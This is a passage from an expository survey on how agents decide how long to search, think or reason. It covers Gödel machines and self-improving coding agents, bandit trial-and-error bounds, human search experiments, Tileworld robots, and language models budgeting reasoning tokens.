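The right-hand side includes both what the machine might gain by searching longer and the time that would take. Suppose a machine with 50 years left makes 1,000 paperclips a year while it searches. It finds new software that would make 1,050 a year but would delete the proof searcher. Switching now yields 52,500 paperclips. If one more year of search would produce software that makes 1,200 a year, continuing yields 1,000 + 49 × 1,200 = 59,800, so the inequality is false and the machine keeps searching. If finding that software would take another 40 years, continuing yields only 52,000, and the machine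 should switch now if it can prove that switching yields more.

Schmidhuber's optimality theorem follows almost immediately. If the axioms are consistent, any switch the machine makes is better than waiting for the searcher to find an alternative, because the inequality it must prove before switching compares those two options. The proof must also account for any later rewrites the new software might make. Schmidhuber concludes that the levels of deciding how to decide reduce to one.

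This removes the regress from the decision to switch, but the axioms still contain forecasts. To prove that an option yielding 52,500 paperclips is better than one yielding 52,000, the machine needs axioms that determine how long it would take to find the better software. If the axioms don't determine this, the machine can't prove that either option is better, and by default it continues as before. In the example, it could spend all 50 years using its original software and make 50,000 paperclips.

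The machine doesn't always need exact figures. It may be easy to prove that doubling the speed of a much-used subroutine is worth a few seconds of rewriting. Schmidhuber describes a machine with an empty fridge at 8 p.m., when the shops close at 8.30. It has no time to find the best route, but it may be able to prove that it should set off now and plan the details later. Another machine, with a life of 100 years, might prove that it should spend ten of them building faster hardware. If it produces nothing during those ten years, its rate of output must then rise by more than 11 per cent to increase its lifetime total.

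The designer also decides how the machine divides its time before it has proved anything. Schmidhuber's first proof searcher is a version of Levin's search, so it gives each way of generating proofs a share of the time set by an initial probability. The machine can change these shares, or the split between searching and acting, only after it uses the original settings to find a proof that it should. The theorem's guarantee therefore depends on the initial search order. It guarantees that a switch is better than waiting, but not that the machine will ever find one.

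Some useful rewrites cannot be proved useful, because every consistent formal system that includes arithmetic leaves some truths unprovable. The machine may also be unable to prove that it can trust its successor, a problem that Fallenstein and Soares described for self-rewriting agents.

### Replacing proofs with tests

Nobody has proved that a realistic change to a modern AI system would be beneficial overall, and Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, consider such a proof impossible in practice. Their system tests its changes instead. It starts with one coding agent, a language model plus the code that gives the model its tools and instructions. The agent edits this code to produce a new agent, while the model stays the same. The system tests each new agent on programming tasks and keeps every one that can still edit code. It then picks a parent for the next edit,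 favouring agents that score well and have few offspring.

After 80 rounds, the share of tasks solved rose from 20 to 50 per cent on SWE-bench, which consists of repairs to real software, and from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent on Polyglot, which consists of exercises in several programming languages. One run on SWE-bench took about two weeks. Progress was slower if the original agent made all the edits, or if the system kept only the latest agent. The best agent's ancestors included two agents that scored worse than their parents, so a rule that accepted only immediate improvements would have ended that line before it produced the best agent.

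Tests use up resources, as proofs do, so Zhang and colleagues rationed them. They first tested each new agent on 10 tasks, then tested those that could still edit code on 50 more. On SWE-bench, an agent that solved over 40 per cent of these and ranked in the top two went on to 200 tasks. The system could not change these thresholds or how it chose parents. Zhang and colleagues also assumed that an agent better at programming tasks is better at improving itself.

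Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026), in *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, found that this assumption often fails. An agent's own score was only weakly related to how good its descendants became. Their system therefore judges an agent by the combined test results of the agent and all its descendants. It scored 56.7 per cent on a 60-task sample of SWE-bench, while the Darwin version used 2.38 times as much computing time.

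The Huxley version also has an explicit rule for dividing its budget between testing old agents and making new ones. It makes a new agent whenever N^α is at least the number of agents it has, where N is the number of tests so far and α is a constant between 0 and 1. If α is 1/2, a system with 10 agents makes the eleventh after 100 tests and the twelfth after 121. The rule doesn't require an estimate of the next agent's value, but the designer has to choose α.

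Wang and colleagues proved that a system which knew the true long-term value of each line of descent could make the same choices as a Gödel machine. They assumed that finding proofs uses none of the budget, that the system can repeat any test under the same conditions, and that only the final agent counts. These assumptions remove much of what made the original problem hard, since a Gödel machine has to collect its rewards during the same life in which it searches.

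Later systems improved the edits. In *Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), an agent compares several of its own attempts, or its own attempt with another agent's, before it edits its code. This raised a small open model's score on Polyglot from 50.8 to 93.3 per cent without changing the model. In *Hyperagents* (2026), the procedure that produces the edits can also be edited. But *Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?* (2026) points out that a higher final score doesn't show that any particular edit fixed the failure that prompted it.

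In *Statistical Gödel Machines*, Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025) try to recover part of the guarantee that is lost by relying on tests. Their system accepts a change only if statistical evidence supports it, and limits the probability of ever accepting a change that is not an improvement. For example, a system could allow a 2.5 per cent risk on the first decision, 1.25 per cent on the second, and so on, for a total of at most 5 per cent. By the tenth decision the allowed risk is about 0.005 per cent, so the system needs much more testing to accept a change and is more likely to reject good ones.

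An experiment in *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (Darzi, Balija and He, 2026) bears directly on the circularity problem because it counts the test runs a system uses in learning to predict against its budget. The system estimates how good an edit will be before testing it, which it learns to do by first trying 96 edits. On HumanEval+, a set of short programming problems, this preparation used 7,296 of the 8,496 test runs in the budget. That left enough runs to test only 24 more edits, while a system that selected parents by the Huxley method could test 176 with the same budget.

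With GPT-4o, the predicting system's final agent solved 87.0 per cent of new problems, against 85.1 for the Huxley method. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, the figures were 86.6 and 86.5. The larger difference could be due to chance, since its 95 per cent interval runs from −0.9 to 4.7 points. The benefit of learning to predict therefore roughly made up for the 86 per cent of the budget it used. A system that could reuse the predictor in later searches might gain more.

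### How much trial and error is enough

A machine that makes the same choice many times can learn what each option is worth by trying it. Suppose the machine can make each clip with process A, which succeeds 50 per cent of the time, or process B, which succeeds 40 per cent of the time, but it doesn't know these rates. Each attempt with B produces a tenth of a clip less, on average, than an attempt with A. But the machine can't be sure that B is worse until it has tried B often enough.

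The statisticians Tze Leung Lai and Herbert Robbins worked out in 1985 how often is enough. As *On Lai's Upper Confidence Bound in Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024) explains, a good rule has to try each inferior option about

ln(T) / KL

times in T rounds, when T is large. KL measures how easily the results of that option can be told apart from those of the best one. For the factory it is 0.4 × ln(0.4/0.5) + 0.6 × ln(0.6/0.5), or about 0.020.

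| Clips attempted | Attempts with B | Share of all attempts | Clips lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 343 | 34% | 34 |
| 1,000,000 | 686 | 0.07% | 69 |
| 1,000,000,000 | 1,029 | 0.0001% | 103 |

The logarithm comes from how sure the factory must be before it rejects B. If B were really as good as A, the chance that it would do this badly in n attempts would fall roughly as e^(−0.02n). Wrongly rejecting a good process could reduce output in all T rounds, so the factory has to get the chance of this mistake down to about 1/T, which takes ln(T)/0.02 attempts.

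Lai and Robbins also found a rule that achieves this. The factory estimates each process optimistically, at the upper end of what the results so far make plausible, and uses the one with the highest estimate. The estimate for a neglected process slowly rises, so the factory eventually tries it again. Poor early results therefore can't rule out a process permanently, unlike the pessimistic prior that kept an earlier machine from ever studying.

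The logarithmic minimum applies only to rules that do well whatever the true rates are. A factory that always uses A loses nothing here because A is better, but it would lose in every round if B were better. In *Regret lower bounds and extended Upper Confidence Bounds policies*, Salomon, Audibert and El Alaoui (2011) proved the related result that no rule can always pick the better of two learning methods by observing its environment, so trial and error still leaves open which kind of trial and error to use.

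The losses also depend on how different the options are. If the two success rates are very close, the factory needs many more attempts to tell them apart, though it loses less on each one. *Learning the distribution with largest mean* (2017) notes that a limit on total loss that holds for any difference grows as √(KT), where K is the number of options. This is faster than logarithmic growth, but the average loss per round still shrinks towards zero.

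### Testing promises by acting on them

The factory repeats one choice, but most agents face a different choice each time. *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) extends trial and error to this case. In one example, a version of Savage's bet on π, an agent chooses between a sure 0.6 and a payoff equal to a distant binary digit of π. Most people would take the 0.6, and the theory is meant to explain why that is reasonable.

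The agent has a list of hypotheses, which are programs that recommend an option in each round and predict its reward. The paper calls the prediction a promise. The agent also makes its own estimate of what it will receive. It has to meet two requirements:

- In the long run, its estimates are not higher on average than the rewards it gets.
- If a hypothesis keeps promising more than the agent's own estimate, the agent must keep testing it by following its recommendation. It may go on rejecting the hypothesis only if the rewards in those tests fall short of the promises by a total that grows without limit.

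Oesterheld and colleagues show that an agent can meet both by running an auction in every round. Each hypothesis has an account and bids the reward it promises, or its account balance if that is lower. The agent follows the highest bidder, subtracts the bid from that account and adds the reward. Every account also receives a small allowance, so even a hypothesis with a bad record gets another chance now and then. In round n, for example, the i-th hypothesis might receive 1/(n × i²).

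Suppose the first hypothesis on the list always recommends the digit of π and promises 0.9, while another recommends the sure 0.6 and promises 0.6. The digits average 0.5. Once the second hypothesis has enough in its account to bid 0.6, the first wins only by bidding more, so it loses at least 0.1 on average each time. Its allowance over a million rounds totals about 14, enough for roughly 140 such tests at most. The agent therefore takes the 0.6 almost every time, without calculating any digit in advance or starting with a belief about how the digits behave.

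An agent could test predictions about the value of research in the same way, so this is the most direct reply to the circularity problem so far. An estimate of a prediction's value is still a prediction, but the agent learns whether to trust it by acting on it.

The theory covers only myopic choices, in which the agent seeks the highest reward in the present round regardless of the effect on later rounds. Research that increases reward only in later rounds would look worthless, unless a single round covered both the research and the production that follows. The guarantees also hold only in the limit, so an agent could meet both requirements and still choose badly for the first trillion rounds. The agent also needs slightly more computing power than the hypotheses it tests. Otherwise the list would include a program that predicts the agent's choice, always recommends a different one and promises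 the maximum reward, and the agent would never test it.

Oesterheld and colleagues acknowledge that their theory does not tell an agent how best to use ten hours on a particular computer, and they say that a theory that did so "cannot exist". Russell and Subramanian's bounded optimality instead requires the designer to build an agent that makes the best use of its time and hardware. The agents Oesterheld and colleagues describe are easier to build, but they behave well only eventually.

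They also object to judging agents by hindsight, as worst-case guarantees do. In their example, a predictor sets the value of two options according to the probability p that the agent takes the first. The first option is worth 1/4 + p/2, and the second is always worth p/4 more. An agent that always takes the first option receives 0.75, which is 0.25 less than the second was worth. An agent that always takes the second receives 0.25 and has no shortfall, since both options were worth the same. A rule that minimises the shortfall would therefore choose the second agent, even though it receives a third as much. The objection doesn't affect the ski rental proof, because the number of steps to the insight there doesn't depend on the machine's choice.

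### Mistakes that end the search

Trial and error also works only if the machine survives its errors. If each attempt with process B has a 1 per cent chance of destroying the factory, a rule that tries B 343 times in the first thousand rounds leaves the factory with a 3 per cent chance of surviving. The coding agents avoid this problem because researchers run them in isolated environments and can discard any agent that breaks itself. A machine that has to experiment on its only factory would need to forecast which experiments are safe before trying them.

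Some choices also can't be repeated. Schmidhuber points out that if the value of a behaviour is the total reward over the machine's life, testing one behaviour takes the whole life. The paperclip machine that can study for two years of its 50 is in nearly this position. A useless study would lose it only 2,000 of 50,000 paperclips, while skipping a useful one could lose it far more. But the same reasoning supports a second study and a third, and 25 of them would fill all 50 years, so the machine needs a limit on its total study time. If the limit is five years, it can lose at most 5,000 paperclips, but it will miss any improvement that takes more than five years to find.

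## People and simulated robots using simple stopping rules

People routinely stop searching and thinking without proof that their stopping rule is good. In experiments, researchers can measure how much worse such a rule does than the best strategy for the task if they can calculate that strategy. If they can't, they can still compare several rules with one another.

### Which project to check first

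Gabaix, Laibson and colleagues (2006), in *Costly Information Acquisition*, paid 129 people to play ten games, each with three projects. In one game, a safe project always paid $1, a long shot had a 9 per cent chance of paying $21, and a favourite had a 76 per cent chance of paying $10. Players could spend $1 per project to find out whether the long shot, the favourite or both would pay. They then took a project that was certain to pay.

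This is a version of Weitzman's Pandora's box problem, so the best strategy is to start with the project with the highest reservation price. The economists compared this strategy with a rule they call directed cognition, which values each check as if the player had to choose a project immediately afterwards.

| Project | Reservation price | Gain if this check is the last |
|---|---|---|
| Long shot | (0.09 × 21 − 1) / 0.09 = $9.89 | 0.09 × (21 − 1) − 1 = $0.80 |
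| Favourite | (0.76 × 10 − 1) / 0.76 = $8.68 | 0.76 × (10 − 1) − 1 = $5.84 |

The best strategy is therefore to check the long shot first, but a player following directed cognition checks the favourite first. The rule is myopic, so it doesn't account for the player's option to check the favourite after a disappointing result from the long shot.

In the five games where directed cognition and the best strategy gave different first moves, 63 per cent of players' first moves followed directed cognition and 34 per cent followed the best strategy. In the other five games, both rules gave the same first move, and 74 per cent of players' first moves matched it, so about a quarter fitted neither rule.

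The players who followed directed cognition lost very little money. In the game above, the best strategy earns $7.11 on average and directed cognition earns $7.03. Across all five games where the rules disagree, the difference is between 2 and 10 cents. Working out the better order was hardly worth a player's effort, but a player could be sure of that only by comparing the two strategies, which is the work the simple rule avoids. Because the differences are so small, these games can't show whether people would remain myopic if it cost them a lot of money.

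### Eight goods and not enough time

In a second experiment, 388 students chose repeatedly among eight goods, each with ten attributes that added or subtracted some cents. The students saw the first attribute of every good and could click on boxes to reveal the others, one at a time. In some games they had a fixed time of between 10 and 49 seconds. In others, they had 25 minutes to play as many games as they liked, so a long search in one game left less time for the rest.

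Here directed cognition considers opening one or more further boxes for a single good. If the good's estimated value is x cents away from its best rival, and the new boxes would change the estimate with a standard deviation of σ, the expected gain is

w(x, σ) = σ × φ(x/σ) − |x| × Φ(−|x|/σ)

where φ is the density of the standard normal distribution and Φ is its cumulative probability. For example, suppose a good is 51 cents behind the leader, and three more boxes would change its estimate with a standard deviation of 63.2 cents. Opening them is worth 7.5 cents, or 2.5 cents a box. The rule opens the boxes with the highest gain per box, then calculates again. When the player controls the time, it stops once the highest gain per box falls below the value of the time needed to open one.

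Gabaix and colleagues adopted this rule partly because even a supercomputer could not calculate the best strategy. That strategy depends on 17 quantities at once: the estimated value of each good, how uncertain each estimate still is, and the time left. Directed cognition replaces this calculation with eight separate problems, each involving only the two quantities in the formula.

The rule still earns at least 91 per cent as much as the best strategy in the games with fixed times, and at least 71 per cent when the player controls the time. These figures apply only to games of this kind, and one can construct others in which the rule loses almost everything. A player would therefore need some reason to think the game was of this kind before adopting the rule.

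The rule predicted people's final choices in 54 per cent of the games with fixed times, compared with 13 per cent for a random guess. It also predicted which games people would search longest when they controlled the time, with a correlation of 0.66 between its searches and theirs across 160 games. The correlation was close to zero for rules that stop at the first good to reach a set standard.

Directed cognition was less accurate in predicting the total amount of searching. Gabaix and colleagues estimated from the advertised pay that a player's time was worth half a cent a second. At that rate, a player following directed cognition would open about 16 boxes a game, but people opened 26. They would have earned more by searching less in each game and playing more games. People were also more likely to stop after opening many boxes, regardless of what the remaining boxes were worth, though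 this may be a sensible habit in general.

Gabaix and colleagues also assume that working out the gain from each search takes no effort. They say this is unrealistic but convenient, because it cuts off the regress. Their results therefore show that people behave roughly as if they made these calculations, but not how people could make them with limited effort or why they would trust the answer.

### Planning a route one click at a time

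Psychologists have also measured how close people come to the best strategy when they plan several moves ahead. In one experiment, 95 people guided a cartoon spider through a web. Each route had three stops, and each stop added or subtracted 5 or 10 points. Players could click on a stop to see its points before they moved, but each click delayed them by three seconds. The psychologists calculated the best strategy for clicking by working backwards through more than four billion possible patterns of revealed points.

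On average, players earned 0.92 points a round less than the best strategy would have earned with the same number of clicks, and 4.94 points more than random clicking would have. These figures measure how well players chose where to look, but not whether they looked the right number of times. Judging that requires knowing how much each player minded a three-second delay, which the psychologists had inferred from the player's own clicks.

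The best strategy stops mainly when one route is well ahead of the next best. People tended to do the same, but the size of the lead affected them much less than it should have. They were better at adapting where they looked. In a later version, players could click on the stops in any order. When the largest gains and losses were at the ends of the routes, players were more likely to start there than anywhere else.

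A rule that valued each click as if it were the last earned few points in this task and predicted people's clicks badly. This seems to conflict with the success of directed cognition. One likely reason for the difference is that directed cognition can value several boxes as a single step, so it is less likely to stop when one box alone could not change the choice. Another is that myopia lost people only a few cents in the project games, where they did look myopic.

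The participants who played the spider also had advantages that people often lack. The experimenters told them how likely each number of points was, let them practise and showed them the score after every round. Their good performance doesn't show that they could have planned as well in an unfamiliar web.

### Learning how much to think

Practice could supply some of the forecasts an agent needs to decide how much to think. Lieder, Plunkett and colleagues (2014), in *Algorithm selection by rational metareasoning as a model of human strategy selection*, likened a person choosing a way of thinking to a computer choosing a method for sorting a list. The best method depends on the list, so the computer has to predict how each method will perform. Their solution chose sorting methods better than existing techniques, and they used the same theory to model how people choose strategies.

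Lieder and Griffiths (2017) concluded in *Strategy selection as rational metareasoning* that people gradually learn to use mental shortcuts more rationally, even though the shortcuts sometimes fail. In their model, a person learns to predict how well each strategy will perform, then chooses the one with the best balance of benefit and effort.

Suppose someone has learned that a careful method is right 90 per cent of the time and takes 30 seconds, while a quick guess is right 70 per cent of the time and takes 5 seconds. If a right answer earns 10 cents and each second is worth 0.05 cents, the careful method gains an average of 7.5 cents per question after subtracting the value of the time, and the guess gains 6.75. If a right answer earns only 1 cent, the careful method loses 0.6 cents and the guess gains 0.45. The person can therefore switch methods when the reward changes from one question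 to the next, without first trying both at the new reward.

This flexibility distinguishes the model from two earlier theories of how people learn which strategy to use. Lieder and Griffiths (2015), in *When to use which heuristic*, found that these theories can explain how people adapt when every problem is of the same type. Their own model also explains how people adapt to a mixture of problem types.

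Like a program trained on past problems, a person who learns this way may misjudge problems of a new kind. Learning also requires feedback that reveals the mistake. Gabaix and colleagues found no sign that their players improved with practice, though each played about 29 games in which the player chose how long to spend. After each game, players saw how much they had earned so far, but not how much they would have earned by stopping sooner. This may be why they kept searching for too long.

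### Robots that keep or drop their plans

In a changing world, a robot's plan may also become out of date while the robot is carrying it out. If the robot stops to reconsider too often, it gets little done, but if it never reconsiders, it may keep heading for something that is no longer there.

Kinny and Georgeff (1991), in *Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents*, compared robots that reconsider their plans more or less often. They used a simplified version of Tileworld, a simulated grid on which holes appear and disappear, where a robot scores points by reaching a hole before it vanishes. A bold robot finishes its plan before reconsidering, while a cautious one reconsiders after every move. A robot's performance depended on how often it reconsidered, how fast the world changed, how much the robot knew and how reliably its actions worked. *Introducing the Tileworld*, which first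 described the grid, had proposed that the right strategy for controlling reasoning depends largely on the environment, and these results supported that hypothesis.

Schut and Wooldridge, in *Principles of Intention Reconsideration*, ran a later version of the comparison on a 20-by-20 grid. A new hole appeared every 60 to 240 steps of the world's clock and lasted 240 to 960 steps. They varied how many steps the world took per robot step, from 1 to 80, and how many robot steps it took to make a plan, from zero to four. They ran each combination 25 times and measured the robot's score as a share of the points it could have earned.

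When planning took no time, the bold robot did better than the cautious one in worlds that took fewer than about 28 steps for each of the robot's. In faster worlds, the cautious robot did better. At about 28 steps, a hole lasts for between 9 and 34 of the robot's moves.

The bold robot sometimes won even when planning was free, perhaps because these robots chose the nearest hole whenever they reconsidered. A cautious robot may therefore have kept turning aside for new holes when it would have done better to finish its journey. Free reconsideration, like free evidence, is sure to be harmless only if the agent uses it well, which here would mean keeping its plan when that was the better choice.

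When planning took four steps, the cautious robot's performance suffered most. To reach a hole ten squares away, a bold robot plans once and moves ten times, which takes 14 steps. A cautious robot plans before every move and takes 50.

In *Filtering as a Reasoning-Control Strategy*, Pollack tested a version of Tileworld in which the robot also had to carry tiles, manage its fuel and build stockpiles. The experiment compared 14 degrees of commitment to a plan at 11 rates of change, with 51 runs of each combination. The most committed robot did better on average than the least committed at every rate, though at the slowest and fastest rates the difference could have been due to chance.

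As the world changed faster, the advantage of commitment first rose and then fell. In a slow world, the robot has time to think about everything, so it gains little by thinking less. As the world speeds up, thinking uses time that the robot needs for acting. But in a very fast world, the robot can complete only a few tasks, so it loses more by ignoring a good new opportunity.

A designer therefore can't apply the figure of 28 from one world to another. In Schut and Wooldridge's experiment it applied when planning took no time, and in Pollack's the least committed robot did not do better at any speed of change. To choose between boldness and caution in advance, a robot would have to know how fast its world changes and how long its own planning takes.

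### Letting the robot choose when to reconsider

Schut and Wooldridge also built an adaptive robot, which decides during its journey whether to reconsider. Ideally, it would reconsider exactly when doing so would change its plan. They recognised that this describes the desired behaviour without saying how to produce it, which was also Rain's complaint about the natural rule for preparation. They turned it into a procedure by adapting Russell and Wefald's method for choosing between thinking and acting. The robot continues towards its hole if

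distance to the hole < average distance to a square / estimated number of new holes

where the new holes are those that have appeared since it last reconsidered. If the average distance is 8 squares and two holes have probably appeared, the robot continues only if its own hole is less than 4 squares away.

When planning took no time, the adaptive robot did better than both the bold and the cautious robot at every speed. When planning took four steps, it scored about as well as the bold robot but made far fewer moves.

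The adaptive robot also reconsidered more often when planning took longer. Schut and Wooldridge explain that more can change while the robot is planning. But the formula subtracts nothing for the time a new plan takes, although their general theory does. A robot that counted this time would have a reason to reconsider less often.

The robot could apply the formula only because its designers had told it how often holes appear. They also assumed that this rate never changed, and left the problem of having the robot learn it to later work. The experiment shows that a robot can use a good forecast of its world to decide when to think, but not how a robot without such a forecast could justify the formula or how much time it should spend learning the rate.

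### How far these robots were from the best

All these experiments compared the robots only with one another. Simari and Parsons pointed out in *On Approximating the Best Decision for an Autonomous Agent* that nobody knew how far any of the robots fell short of the best possible performance. They tried to find out by calculating the best move for every situation in advance.

On a grid with n squares on each side, the robot can be on any of n² squares, and each square may or may not contain a hole. The number of situations is therefore

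n² × 2^(n²)

The number of states is about a million for a 4 by 4 grid and 839 million for a 5 by 5 grid, which was roughly the largest that Simari and Parsons could calculate directly. For the 20 by 20 grid it is about 10^123.

For larger grids they used approximations. One includes only the nearest hole, which reduces the 20 by 20 grid to 160,000 situations. However, it treats two equally near holes as equally good, even when one is better because other holes are close to it. Another includes several holes, and a third combines the solutions for four overlapping 4 by 4 grids.

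On a 7 by 7 grid, the approximations did better than the adaptive robot. The true best strategy is at least as good as any approximation, so the robot fell short of it by at least the gap between the robot and the approximations. On the 20 by 20 grid, the approximations ignored too much and did worse than the adaptive robot, but nobody knows how far the robot was from the best strategy there.

As with bounded optimality, even an exact solution would be best only for the probabilities that the designer put into the calculation.

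*Intention Reconsideration in Artificial Agents* argues that existing rules for when to reconsider a plan are too vague to use, suit only one task, or take too much computation. It proposes that an agent should reconsider whenever an option that conflicts with its plan looks valuable enough by some measure that takes almost no computation to check. In Tileworld, for example, a robot might reconsider whenever a new hole appears within two squares of it.

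With such a trigger, deciding whether to think takes almost no effort, which mostly avoids the regress. But two squares may be too few or too many, depending on the world, and the robot can't tell which without experience of its world or a forecast from its designer.

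## Language models deciding how long to reason

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. A reasoning model writes out some working before it answers, in which it can try an approach, check a result or start again. Every token of working takes time and computation, so the model is in effect always choosing between thinking further and answering. An agent built on such a model can also call a tool, for example to run a test or search the web, and get evidence that it could not have reached by reasoning. *Calibrate-Then-Act* (2026) treats this choice much like the factory's decision whether to run another test.

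Unlike the adaptive robot, which had a formula for when to reconsider its plan, a reasoning model usually learns during training when to stop reasoning.

### An exam with one budget for all the questions

Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Hard, Not Smart*, tested whether models can divide a token budget between problems. Each exam had 5, 10 or 20 mathematics questions, with the points for each written beside it. The model saw all the questions at once, was told how many tokens it could use in total, and had to score as many points as possible. It could work in any order, skip questions and come back to them. They made 50 exams of each length and varied the order of the questions. They also varied the points, giving every question 10, each question a random number from 1 to 15, or more to either the harder or the easier questions.

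They tested seven models: two small ones distilled from DeepSeek-R1, three Qwen3 models with 8 to 32 billion parameters, and preview versions of DeepSeek-V4 Flash and Pro. The table shows the average correlation between the number of tokens a model used on a question and each of three factors that might have influenced that number.

| Feature of the question | 5 questions | 10 questions | 20 questions |
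|---|---|---|---|
| Later position in the exam | −0.17 | −0.38 | −0.48 |
| Greater difficulty | +0.33 | +0.26 | +0.11 |
| More points | 0.00 | +0.04 | +0.11 |

The models mostly started at the top and worked down, putting less effort into later questions. They put more effort into hard questions once they had begun them, but difficulty had little effect on which questions they tried first. The five smaller models did substantial work on 80 per cent of the questions in the shortest exams and 40 per cent in the longest. DeepSeek-V4 Flash worked on about 4.5 questions out of 10 and only 4.7 out of 20.

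To find out which questions were worth attempting, Fan and colleagues also gave each model every question separately, with up to 40,960 tokens. They then ranked the questions by points per token used, giving wrong answers zero points. In one set of ten-question exams, 59 per cent of the questions that models worked on ranked among the best, the same share that random choice would have achieved. Models used about a third of their tokens on questions they had got wrong with the larger budget.

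In exams with 20 questions, the models scored 5 percentage points lower with a shared token budget than when each question had a separate prompt and an equal share of the tokens. With five questions, they scored 2.6 points higher with the shared budget. Poor allocation may not explain the whole gap in the longer exams, because separate prompts also remove the distraction of the other questions. Asking the models to plan their token use made the five smaller ones cover more questions, but it did not direct their effort towards the valuable questions.

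Part of this failure is excusable, because a model can't determine how many tokens a question needs before trying it. But the prompt gave each question's point value. In a second experiment, on predicting the output of short Python functions, the budget was enough for about three typical questions, and the models again took them almost exactly in order. Suppose an exam has 20 such questions with random points from 1 to 15, and a model can answer any three. The first three yield 24 points on average, while the three with the most points, which can be chosen without predicting difficulty, yield about 42.

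### Choosing a method within one problem

Models seem to adapt better when they have only one problem to solve. In *Are More Tokens Rational?*, Hu, Roshan and Varma (2026) gave DeepSeek R1 and V3, and two versions of Qwen3-Next, a table of trials and a logical rule. The models had to find which two of 3 to 16 variables determined the result. They could check the possible pairs one by one, or go through the trials and cross out the pairs each trial ruled out.

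With few variables, the models mostly checked pairs, and as the number of variables grew, they crossed them out more often. The developers had not penalized these models for using tokens in training, so Hu and colleagues concluded that economical thinking can emerge without such a penalty.

The models crossed out pairs less often when the rule was "exactly one of the two variables is 1". Hu and colleagues attribute this to trials ruling out fewer pairs under this rule than under "both are 1", which is doubtful. Suppose 8 of the 16 variables are 1 in some trial, and all 120 pairs are equally likely. Under "both are 1", a positive result leaves 28 pairs and a negative one leaves 92, for an average of about 77 when weighted by the probability of each result. Under "exactly one", the trial leaves 64 or 56 pairs, for a weighted average of about 60. Crossing out may still be harder under this rule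 because the remaining pairs are harder to keep track of, but the study did not measure that effort. It also did not set a penalty for using tokens, so it can't show whether the models stopped thinking at the right point.

### Thinking when it would be better to act

In *The Danger of Overthinking*, Cuadron, Li and colleagues (2025) tested 19 models as agents repairing real software. The models were from the generation of OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1, and some had no special training in reasoning. Some agents kept planning and hardly touched the code. Others issued a chain of actions without waiting to see whether the first had worked. Others gave up because they predicted failure, without testing the prediction. Another model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored about 4,000 runs from 0 to 10 on how much the agent preferred reasoning to feedback, without being told whether the repair had succeeded.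 Models with higher scores solved fewer problems.

Overthinking in this sense is different from using many tokens. With o1 set to high effort, the agent solved 29.1 per cent of the problems for $1,400. With low effort, it solved 21.0 per cent for $400, and its overthinking score was slightly higher. When the low-effort version ran twice and only the attempt with the lower overthinking score was kept, it solved 27.3 per cent for $800.

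The largest improvement came from letting o1 call tools through a built-in format instead of ordinary text. It then solved 47.7 per cent of the tasks, and its overthinking score fell from 2.43 to 1.05. Some of its apparent bad judgement about when to act may therefore have been trouble calling tools.

Later models still make such mistakes. In *CCTU* (2026), a test of tool use under complicated constraints, most models did better with thinking mode on, but Claude Opus 4.6 and Kimi K2.5 did not. When a search failed, Opus without thinking adjusted its query and found the answer, while Opus with thinking changed several settings at once and never found the right combination. *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?* (2026) describes an agent that wrongly concluded, through reasoning, that it could not access a document, and so never searched for it.

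*DyCon* (2026) reports that the right answer typically first appears about a third of the way through QwQ-32B's reasoning, and 43 per cent of the way through that of a small Qwen3 model. Counting all the later steps as waste would be an overstatement, because the answer is still unverified when it first appears and some of those steps may be checks worth making.

Agents can also stop too soon. In *Thinking Before Thinking*, Dahal, Bakhtin and colleagues (2026) gave an agent using GPT-5.5 up to 1,200 model calls to rebuild a program from its documentation. The agent used about 18 per cent of those calls, and it passed about 64 per cent of the tests whether its limit was 400 calls or 1,200.

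### Charging for tokens during training

The most direct remedy is to include the cost of reasoning in the reward that trains the model. De Sabbata, Sumers and colleagues (2024), in *Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models*, based their reward on the value of computation:

reward = log P(answer | question, reasoning) − log P(answer | question) − 0.1 × tokens

P is the probability that the model itself assigns to the known correct answer. If reasoning raises P from 10 to 80 per cent, the gain is ln 8, or about 2.1, which offsets the penalty for 21 tokens.

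For each training question, the model wrote four pieces of reasoning, and De Sabbata and colleagues trained it to imitate those with above-average rewards. Because they compared each piece only with others for the same question, reasoning longer than 21 tokens could be kept, and some was. The trained version of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters used 146 tokens on average. A version trained similarly but without the token penalty used 215 and was about as accurate. A smaller Llama model learned to use 72 tokens on questions it could already answer without reasoning, and 145 on the rest.

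On a broader test they had not been trained for, the two models used 28 and 36 per cent fewer tokens than versions trained without the penalty. The smaller model scored higher than its counterpart (29.5 against 27.0), but the larger one scored lower (36.4 against 40.2). De Sabbata and colleagues did not test the method on agents, which would also need a penalty for using tools.

Kassenaar, Yang and François-Lavet (2026), in *Learning When to Think*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model to begin each response by naming one of three modes: almost no thinking, short or long. The reward for a correct answer starts at 1.3 in the first mode and falls with every token. In the short mode it starts at 1.2 and falls more slowly, and in the long mode it is always 1. The first mode therefore gives the highest reward below about 800 tokens, the short mode from there to about 3,000, and the long mode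 beyond that. During training, an answer also counted as wrong if it exceeded 1,024 tokens in the first mode or 3,000 in the short mode.

On a standard set of 500 mathematics problems, the model's average response fell from 4,796 tokens to 2,811, while its accuracy fell from 79.6 to 78.2 per cent. It used the quickest mode mostly for easy problems and the long mode for hard ones. Without further training, it used 76 per cent fewer tokens than the original model on primary-school problems, but only 12 per cent fewer on difficult competition problems, where less of the reasoning could be cut.

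An earlier version of the method failed on Countdown, a puzzle about combining numbers to reach a target. Correct solutions took about 300 tokens, and longer reasoning rarely solved the remaining puzzles. The model soon used one mode for everything because the training problems didn't differ enough in how much reasoning they needed for it to learn when to use each mode.

### Reassessing while the work goes on

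A model that picks a mode with its first word can't switch later if the problem turns out to be harder than it looked. In *MetaCtrl*, Wen, Han and colleagues (2026) trained a separate controller to read a reasoning model's work at paragraph breaks. The controller can let the model continue or direct it to make the derivation more concise, skip unnecessary steps, or finish and answer.

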